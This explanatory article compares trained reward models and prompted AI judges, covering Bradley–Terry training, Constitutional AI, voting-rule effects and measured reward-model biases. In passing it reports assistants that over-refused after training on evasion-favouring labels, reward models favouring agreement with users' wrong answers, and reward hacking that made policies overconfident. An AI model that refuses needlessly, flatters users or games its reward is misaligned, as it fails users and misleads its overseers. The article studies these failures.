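# Trained reward models and prompted AI judges: how each represents human criteria

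## What is a trained reward model, and what is a prompted judge?

Trained reward models and prompted judges are AI systems that developers use in place of people to score the answers of other AI systems. When people choose the better of two answers to the same question, they apply criteria such as accuracy, brevity or the absence of flattery. A trained reward model learns from records of these choices and then gives any answer a single number. It holds its criteria in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A prompted judge is a general language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. It receives the answers along with written criteria, which anyone can read and edit, and returns a score or a choice.

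Developers need an automatic scorer because human judgment costs too much and comes too late. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at about a dollar or more, and the price of one from a leading AI model at less than a cent. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used about 1.3 million prompts (the texts to which a model replies) for reinforcement learning. One human comparison per prompt would have cost $1.3 million at Lambert's lower price, while AI comparisons would have cost less than $13,000. People also couldn't judge the answers in advance, because the model writes them during training and writes different ones as it changes. Testing is less demanding, but human judgment is still expensive for a developer who wants to compare each new version of a model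 with the last one over thousands of questions.

### How reinforcement learning uses the score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The scorer gives the answer a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Training at this stage provides no correct answers, so the policy can learn about quality only from the score.

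In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the policy writes several answers to one prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *RRC*. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. If four answers score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best answer gets an advantage of +1.41, the worst gets −1.41, and the middle two get 0.

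Since the score only approximates what people want, developers usually add a penalty for straying. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, had the policy maximise, at its core, this quantity:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives y, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave y before reinforcement learning began, and β is a number the developer sets. If training has made an answer twenty times as probable, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer's score falls by 0.3.

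The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from human comparisons, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when they come from an AI model's comparisons.

### Building a trained reward model

To train a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues first hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They gave the contractors detailed written instructions and asked them to infer what each user had wanted, using their own best judgment in cases the instructions didn't cover. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, which produced between six and 36 pairs. Every pair became a training example made up of the prompt, the higher-ranked answer and the lower-ranked one. These examples, called preference data, don't include the contractors' reasons.

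An ordinary language model turns text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a last layer converts that list into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed this last layer from a version of GPT-3 that they had already trained on human-written answers, and had the model output one number instead. In the usual design, which Lambert sets out in code, the replacement is a small linear layer that multiplies each entry of the hidden state at the final token by a learned weight and adds up the results. The reward model keeps what the language model learned about language, but it can't explain its scores because it no longer has the layer it would need to generate text.

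What remains is to make the numbers agree with the people. The standard tool is a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) )

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the scores the model gives them, and P is the predicted probability that a person picks A. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the assumption that each answer has a positive strength and that P equals A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of the answer's score, then P = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

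Suppose r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.3. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that a person would pick A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. Training reduces the loss, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If the contractor picked A, the loss is 0.26. If the contractor picked B, the loss is 1.46, and the correction to the gap between the scores is more than three times as strong. Over all the pairs, these corrections adjust the new output layer and the language model beneath it until the predictions fit the choices about as well as they can.

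The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would leave every prediction unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore does not mean "good" on any fixed scale. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. The two answers in a pair always share a prompt, so the data also don't determine how a good answer to one question should score against a good answer to another.

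### Building a prompted judge

A prompted judge needs no preference data and no new layer. The developer takes an existing language model and writes instructions. The practice got its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model), from Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their prompt lists six factors, among them accuracy, depth and creativity. It warns against favouring an answer for its length or for its place in the order, calls for a short explanation, and fixes the exact form of the verdict, with a tie as one option. An invented prompt in the same spirit, with a criterion about flattery, could run like this:

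> Below are a user's question and two answers. Decide which answer is better. Judge by accuracy first and usefulness second. Do not reward flattery: treat praise that the user's work has not earned as a fault. Pay no attention to length or to which answer comes first. Compare the two in a few sentences, then put A or B alone on the last line.
>
> Question: (the user's question)
>
> Answer A: (one answer)
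>
> Answer B: (the other answer)

A judge's prompt contains the criteria, the material to judge, the form of the verdict and, optionally, a request for reasoning. Some developers add worked examples. Others replace the general criteria with a rubric, a list of specific requirements for one task, such as that a reply should name exactly five museum objects. *JudgeBench* (Tan et al., 2024), a test set for judges, includes one prompt that asks only for the preferred answer, without explanation, and another that asks the judge to write its own answer, then analyse the two candidates, then decide.

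Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so a judge's verdict in words has to be turned into a number. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) get this number from the model's probabilities. Their prompt ends where the label of the preferred answer should come next, and they read the probabilities the model assigns to "1" and "2". If they want reasoning, they first have the model write it out and add it to the prompt. Because the order of the answers can sway the result, especially in smaller models, they run each pair in both orders and average the results. They can also score a single answer from 1 to 10 by averaging the ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the answer scores 7.1, which is more informative than a plain 7.

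A reward model gives each answer a single number, so its scores always put the answers in a consistent order. A judge that compares answers in pairs may instead put the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. Wang and colleagues had to build a step to repair such cases.

### One criterion by both routes

Suppose a developer wants a model that does not flatter. A user shares a short story and asks for an opinion. Answer A points out that the ending contradicts the opening and suggests a fix. Answer B calls the story stunning and mentions the same problem in half a sentence. The developer wants Answer A to be rated higher.

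To train a reward model, developers give the pair to a labeler. If the instructions do not mention flattery, the labeler may well choose B, which is kinder, and the data record only that B beat A. The omission is realistic. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark twelve attributes of an answer, from invented facts to moral judgments, and flattery was not among them. If the instructions do mention flattery and the labeler picks A, the data still record only which answer won. The reward model has to learn the criterion from many such pairs, as a tendency to give lower scores to answers with unearned praise.

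A prompted judge receives the sentence about flattery word for word in every prompt. No person reads the story or either answer. Whether "stunning" counts as unearned praise depends on the judge model's weights, which were trained earlier on other people's data for other purposes.

These are the points where a person decides something:

| Decision | For the trained reward model | For the prompted judge |
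|---|---|---|
| What counts as flattery | The developer writes it into the labelers' instructions, or leaves it to their taste | The developer writes it into the prompt |
| Who or what applies the criterion | The developer recruits labelers | The developer picks a language model |
| Which cases teach it | The developer selects the prompts and answers for comparison | None are necessary, though the developer may add examples |
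| How it weighs against other merits | Each labeler decides, pair by pair | The developer decides, if the prompt ranks the criteria; otherwise nobody does |
| How a score comes out | The developer chooses the formula and the zero point | The developer chooses one answer or two, reasoning or none, and a way to turn the verdict into a number |
| Whether the scorer is good enough | The developer tests it on human choices it has not seen | The developer checks a sample of verdicts against people's |

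Small choices in labelling instructions can have lasting effects. In Anthropic's early work, crowdworkers compared replies to harmful requests and were told to choose the more harmless one. A canned refusal is harmless, and the assistants trained on these comparisons refused often. Bai and colleagues think this was probably because the labels favoured evasion. For their new tests, they told workers to prefer the reply that explained itself when replies were equally harmless. But the preference data for their comparison model predated this change, and they suspect its reward model still rewarded evasive replies.

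### Mixed forms

The same Anthropic paper combined the two approaches. Its method, Constitutional AI, starts from a short list of general written principles, such as choosing the less harmful reply. First, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts that invite harm, criticises its own answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. The researchers did this four times per prompt and trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

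The second stage trains a reward model, which Anthropic calls a "preference model". The model from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, acts as a prompted judge. It is given the conversation, the two answers and one of 16 principles, again drawn at random, and has to complete the phrase "The answer is:" with A or B. One of the principles asks which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers store the judgments as probabilities, which gives them 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness, and train the reward model on these mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The reward model then supplies the scores for reinforcement learning, with the principles now encoded in its weights instead of written in a prompt.

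Human decisions also shape less obvious parts of this pipeline. When the feedback model reasoned before answering, its probabilities were almost 0 or 1, because the reasoning already included a choice between the responses. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, since otherwise the policy learned more extreme replies. Policies trained for too long also added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile prompts. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and judged by inspection that this helped.

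Lee and colleagues ran this kind of pipeline with AI labels alone, and human evaluators liked the resulting policies about as well as ones trained from human labels. They also tried skipping the reward model and using the prompted judge's 1-to-10 score directly as the reward. One attraction of this approach is that it avoids relying on a reward model that becomes outdated as training moves the policy away from the early answers the model learned from. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while AI preference data are consistent but biased, because the judge's biases appear throughout the data.

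Generative reward models combine the two approaches by keeping the judge's prompt and written verdict and adding training on human choices. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues start with a prompted judge and preference data. In the simplest version, they train the judge to give a high probability to the label of the answer that people chose. In another, the judge writes out its reasoning first, and they train it to favour reasoning that ends at the human choice over reasoning that ends at the wrong one. In one of their examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The untrained judge credits an answer naming three with a "more comprehensive list". The trained judge points out in its reasoning that the user asked for two, and picks the answer that names two.

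Both of those judges write before they decide, which makes them reasoning judges. Early reasoning judges reasoned only because the prompt told them to. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) traces their development from these, through judges that critique or plan before deciding, to recent ones that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Reasoning makes it harder to turn a verdict into a reward because the judge's probabilities collapse towards 0 or 1, as Bai and colleagues had already found. Wang and colleagues encounter the same problem and avoid it by having the judge compare a policy's answers with one another and counting each answer's wins.

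Trained reward models and prompted judges are best seen as the ends of a range. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, places "semi-scalar" models in between, with one output layer for a number and another for a written critique. The models at either end also mix the two approaches somewhat. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers worked from written instructions, so text helped shape even the simplest kind of reward model. Lambert reports that the leading developers now extensively train the general models used as prompted judges for judging.

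## What does a reward model keep of people's judgments, and what does it add?

A trained reward model keeps a usable summary of which answers people tend to choose, but it loses their reasons, how strongly they felt, and how they differed from one another. Where people's choices don't determine how to score an answer, the score depends on accidental patterns in the preference data and on the tendencies of the base model, the language model from which the developer builds the reward model.

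### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose two labelers read the answers about the short story and both pick the critical one over the flattering one, the first because it is more accurate and the second because it is shorter. The data then contain two identical records. A reward model that learns to reward accuracy fits them, and so does one that learns to reward brevity. Only pairs in which the more accurate answer is not also the shorter one could distinguish the two models, so more data of the same kind would not help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different scoring functions fit the same comparisons, however large the dataset, so an irrelevant feature can look the same as a relevant one.

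The best argument for reward models is also that labelers' choices come without reasons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it, because their judgments rest on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs between aims. A labeler who can't say what makes one letter of condolence warmer than another can still pick the warmer one. Thousands of such picks may teach a reward model a standard that no one could have written into a judge's prompt. But nobody can read the standard afterwards. Methods for recovering principles from preference data are discussed later.

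Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel and who they are. Suppose answer A beats answer B in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between their scores that fits best is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

A 60% preference for A over B can arise in different ways. Every labeler may be close to indifferent and pick A six times out of ten, or six labelers in ten may always pick A while the other four always pick B. Those four may even find A offensive, while the six barely care. In each case, the reward model scores A 0.405 higher than B. Standard training treats labelers as interchangeable, as Halpern and colleagues note, and treats their disagreements as noise around one shared opinion.

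Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeler's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity, passing mood or instructions. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. In an example with invented numbers, 80% of users lose one unit of value each when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 units each. Mentioning the grant therefore gains an average of 3.2 units per user. But users prefer the answer without the grant in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

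Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that more data can't fix this. Even with unlimited samples, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to people. If people gave each answer a numerical rating, a least-squares fit would find the average. According to their results, though, comparisons usually give the right order when the hidden differences scatter people's opinions of every answer in the same way, as random noise would. And if a method gave full weight to strong feelings, a small group with extreme demands could dominate it.

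If a person chooses a little randomly, their choices carry some information about how strongly they prefer an answer. Someone who picks A over B 99 times in 100 presumably cares more than someone who picks it 60 times. Pooling many people's choices destroys this information. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the pooled reward model as representing the taste of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's comparisons, and they calculate how badly real users could fare. In their model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1, and a parameter sets how reliably users pick the answer they value more. At a setting of 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. At that setting, if each user supplies one comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best possible policy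 would give users about 2.5 times the average value that the method achieves. For more reliable users, the worst case under RLHF is at least about twice as bad as the limit for any method, and it can grow exponentially with reliability when training also has to keep the policy close to its starting point. These bounds are for the least favourable populations, and nobody has measured how close real users come to them.

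### How averaging can reverse a majority

When there are only two answers, the majority's favourite always gets the higher score, but with three it may not get the highest. Suppose A is a blunt critique of the short story, B is a gentle critique, and C is the same gentle critique with some padding. From best to worst, 60% of labelers rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although 60% of labelers prefer A to B.

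| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | The fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Three scores have only two independent gaps between them, so they can't reproduce all three percentages. The fitted model does exactly match the labelers' average win rates, which are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C.

An answer's average win rate is called its Borda count, after the voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context always ranks answers by their Borda counts, provided that all pairs are equally common and the model can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its lowest, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Because the predicted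 average rises with the answer's score, an answer with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

Adding answer C, a slightly worse copy of B, changes which answer wins. Without C, A leads B by 0.405. B easily beats C, which raises B's average. Voting theorists call such copies clones, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists sensitivity to them among the faults that reward models inherit from Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to be common with language models, because a model that answers the same prompt many times tends to produce a few distinct answers in many wordings.

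Borda's rule also rewards tactical voting, so labelers who know how training works have a reason to lie. If the 60% who prefer the blunt critique, A, falsely claimed to prefer the padded answer C to B, the Borda counts would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win.

How often such reversals happen in practice depends on details of the data, such as which pairs are compared. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the same population can yield different fitted rewards when the sampled comparisons differ. In the example here, A regains the lead once more than half of all comparisons are between A and B. Many developers also replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A then comes first,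 but a 51% majority counts for as much as a unanimous one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the fitted ranking respects majorities if a single person labels each pair. The reversal therefore needs conflicting votes on the same pair, or presumably on pairs so alike that the reward model treats them as the same.

Real reward models can't assign every answer an arbitrary score, and this creates a separate problem. Ge and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features, as described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). They constructed a case in which the best-fitting reward ranks one answer above another that every voter prefers. The last layer of an ordinary reward model also computes a weighted sum of features, but training shapes those features too,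 so it isn't clear how far the result applies to such models.

Borda's rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may be a sensible default for a chatbot with millions of users. Halpern and colleagues report that its critics complain that it makes bland answers win. A more basic problem is that developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model seldom think of this as choosing a voting rule.

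Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when the hidden context is the labelers' instructions. They used Anthropic's early preference data, in which some comparisons record the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each part and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The helpfulness model agreed with people about helpfulness 72.6% of the time, the harmlessness model 49.5%, which is about chance, and the combined model 68.2%. Training on the mixed data had produced a compromise between the two criteria, although no labeler had applied such a compromise.

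One way to handle conflicting judgments is to use a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number, so that disagreement in the data produces a wide range. In one version of this method, the share of variation in scores explained by the answers themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the mixture. This drop revealed the conflict even though the model wasn't given the instructions behind each comparison. In another version, judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut the preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

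### Traits that reward models overvalue

Even where labelers agree, their choices correlate with surface traits, such as length or a list format, and a reward model can learn to reward the trait instead of quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much this happens with five traits: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each trait, they took 100 questions and had a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite an answer to show more of the trait and otherwise stay the same. Because rewriting itself leaves traces, they then had that version rewritten to remove the trait, and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models trained on the open Skywork preference dataset then scored the same pairs.

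The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. On the whole, people slightly disliked the five traits, but a strong reward model clearly favored them. The presence of a trait had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the model's, on a scale where 0 means no relation and ±1 a perfect one.

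Some of this comes from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. This preference for jargon is small and may not reflect a liking for jargon itself, since expert answers tend to be both better and more technical. When the content was held constant, people liked jargon less than the training data would suggest. The comparisons didn't separate jargon from answer quality, and the reward models seem to have magnified the labelers' slight preference for jargon.

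The results for structure and flattery are more favorable to reward models. On structure, they disagreed with people in only about one case in eight, so they had learned a preference that people really have. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and reward models chose it no more often. Three commercial chatbots prompted to act as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. Although reward models and people chose flattery at similar rates overall, they disagreed on about 41% of the flattery pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

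Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the losing answer had extra jargon, padding or another of the traits. This reduced the average rate of conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large drops for vagueness and jargon. But conflicts over structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and over flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had not been scoring these traits too highly and the new pairs made them penalize the traits too heavily. The study covers single questions in English, with artificial rewrites and only three human votes per pair, so the direction of the larger gaps is more reliable than the exact percentages.

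More recent models overcorrect in a similar way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of the public rankings and one older. The length test gave each model a wrong answer and a right answer to a grade-school maths problem. In one condition the right answer was about as long as the wrong one, at around 170 words. In the other it was padded to nearly 480. The older model favoured the padded answers. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, made the opposite mistake and more often chose a short wrong answer over a long right one.

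The same study found faults that curation had not removed:

- **Hedging.** Opening the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.
- **Agreement with the user.** Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. One of the newer models did so 58% of the time, close to the older model's 63%.
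- **Familiar style.** Scores rose or fell slightly with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, though for some writing styles they reached 0.2 to 0.4.

The hedging result is an example of a criterion that nobody chose. A developer is unlikely to tell labelers to penalize honest doubt, but people may find confident answers more convincing, and labelers who only compare answers can't record that the confidence was unfounded. Removing one trait from the score doesn't guarantee a better score either. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to a reward model's score during reinforcement learning, the policy's answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. A later section covers this kind of reward hacking.

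### Searching a reward model's whole vocabulary

These tests can find only the traits that researchers think to look for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) devised exhaustive token search, which doesn't require researchers to choose traits in advance. They gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer, and sorted the tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

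They ran the search on ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public test set with a leaderboard. Two models by the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, gave very different results. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", along with "wonder" and "hope". The Llama model put "freedom" first, and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanity and words for violence, and the Llama model mostly to fragments of code. Both also ranked terms for minority groups near the bottom, and "homosexuals" got the second-lowest score in the Llama model's entire vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that such terms appear in the training data mainly in rejected answers to hateful prompts, so the model learns to penalise the word instead of the hatred.

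The paper compares the scores with human opinion using data from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of things and concepts from Wikipedia. The data include 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users. For a random pair of items, a reward model agreed with the human order about 65% of the time on average, while two reward models agreed with each other about 78% of the time. (The paper reports these as rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.55.) Volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Volunteers ranked "Universe" 1st, and the models ranked it 320th on average.

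The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because the volunteers are not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question. A reward model may also mark down "Black people" as a reply to a question about the greatest thing ever partly because such a bare reply is odd. But oddness can't explain the whole gap, since "Universe" and thousands of other bare nouns are equally odd and scored higher.

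Christian and colleagues report two more effects of training that nobody intended. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which they take as a sign that the base model's word probabilities influence the reward model's scores. The scores also made finer distinctions among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones, though this pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. Labelers normally pick the better answer rather than the worse one. Christian and colleagues think this may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, where a developer concerned with safety would most want precision.

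### Values inherited from the base model

The two models that differed over "love" and "freedom" had the same developer and the same preference data, which suggested that the difference came from their base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), using ten leading reward models, some built on Gemma and some on Llama. They reworded the question to make 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. The answers were nouns from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

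In response to positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For negative prompts the differences reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The effects were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also favored communion, but by less, with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. On a second dictionary, of moral terms, the Llama-based models gave more weight to authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based models to care, loyalty and sanctity, although the results for negative prompts were less clear.

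The difference exists before any preference training. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama language models themselves gave to the same words. It appeared in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only learned to predict text.

They also compared the language models with a method that runs the mathematics of reinforcement learning backwards. Because RLHF weighs the score against the penalty for straying, anyone with a starting model and a finished one can work out which reward would have turned the first into the second. For a given prompt, that reward is, up to a constant and a scale, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models give an answer. The raw ratio can be huge for nonsense that neither model would ever write, so they multiplied it by the average of the two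 probabilities:

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability under the Gemma model and q the probability under the Llama model. If Llama gives a word a probability of 0.5 and Gemma gives it 0.1, the result is 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48. If both probabilities are a million times smaller, with the same ratio, the result is close to zero. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure recovered all ten. They also applied the measure to a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, using the question about the greatest thing ever. Of the 85,517 tokens in the shared vocabulary, "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the models.

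Christian and colleagues ran controlled training to test whether preference data can erase such a difference. They built reward models from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion, using the same data, the same settings and ordinary Bradley–Terry training. They trained one pair on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons and saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four snapshots, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. As expected, training raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families".

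Further runs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did. The gap between Gemma and Llama largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. For scale, Anthropic's mixture for Constitutional AI had about 318,000.

Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons may not be enough to close the gap between base models. In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during training on the Skywork data, and its gaps with both other models remained after more than 100,000 comparisons. They also examined a pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a striking difference between the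 Gemma and Llama versions. Unlike ordinary reward models, however, these kept the layer that generates text, and their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to write. This may well have preserved its values too, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons would fail to close the gap in an ordinary reward model.

Christian and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. One-word answers restrict which questions researchers can ask, although searches for longer answers in their earlier paper gave similar results. Gemma and Llama split text into different tokens, which complicates comparisons between them. The researchers trained only small reward models themselves and followed only two dimensions of value through training, so other dimensions may need more or less data. They can't yet explain how values pass from the base model into the reward model's scores.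 They infer the effect on chatbots from the highest-scoring words, without training a chatbot on each reward model to see whether users would notice a difference.

Even so, the controlled runs are strong evidence that the base model affects the scores, because nothing else differed between the paired models. A developer who picks Llama over Gemma for its speed or licence also gets a reward model that ranks what matters in life slightly differently. Much of that difference remains after training on a small preference dataset, even though it didn't come from the labelers' judgments.

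## Does a prompted judge decide by the criteria it is given?

A prompted judge often decides by more than its written criteria. The criteria may not settle which answer is better, or the judge may not follow them. A judge can also apply the criteria without error and still reach verdicts rejected by the people whose standard they express. Each of these failures needs its own test, since a judge can match people's choices even where the criteria don't settle which answer is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) test the three separately in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*.

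### When the criteria don't settle the winner

In their example, a user asks, "How can I get to campus?" Answer A offers walking or the bus and mentions that walking is free. Answer B briefly recommends one option. Each answer passes (1) or fails (0) each of the rubric's four criteria, but the rubric doesn't specify how much weight each criterion has.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | One weighting | Another weighting |
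|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Score under the first weighting** | **0.70** | **0.30** | | |
| **Score under the second weighting** | **0.30** | **0.70** | | |

The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner, even though nobody disputes a single pass or fail.

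Pan and colleagues make this precise with the set of admissible weights, meaning every weighting that the rubric allows. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For each criterion k, let x_k be +1 if A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are equal. With w_k as the criterion's weight, A's lead is

lead(w) = Σ w_k · x_k

The rubric supports A only if A's lead is positive under every weighting it allows, and supports B only if that lead is always negative. In the travel example, the lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither. If the developer also required weights of at least 0.3 each for naming two options and mentioning cost, A's lead would be at least 0.20, and the rubric would support A.

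Silent value completion occurs when a judge picks a winner that its rubric does not determine, without stating the trade-off it assumed. The term describes only the judge's output, not what happened inside the model. Most people may agree with the verdict, but a developer who reads it alongside the rubric can't tell that, for example, brevity outweighed information about cost. In another case, the outweighed criterion could be safety.

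Conflicts between criteria are fairly common. HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons of language models, includes people's scores on four criteria. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, one model was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. In the other 22%, each model was better on at least one criterion, or the two tied on all four.

### Whether judges follow an explicit rule

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges respect this limit. Its tasks are simple, such as deciding whether 66 or 11 is larger, so that a program can check every criterion. The five criteria are correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly pick 66, but A includes all the required working and exceeds the word limit, while B stays within the word limit and omits some of the working.

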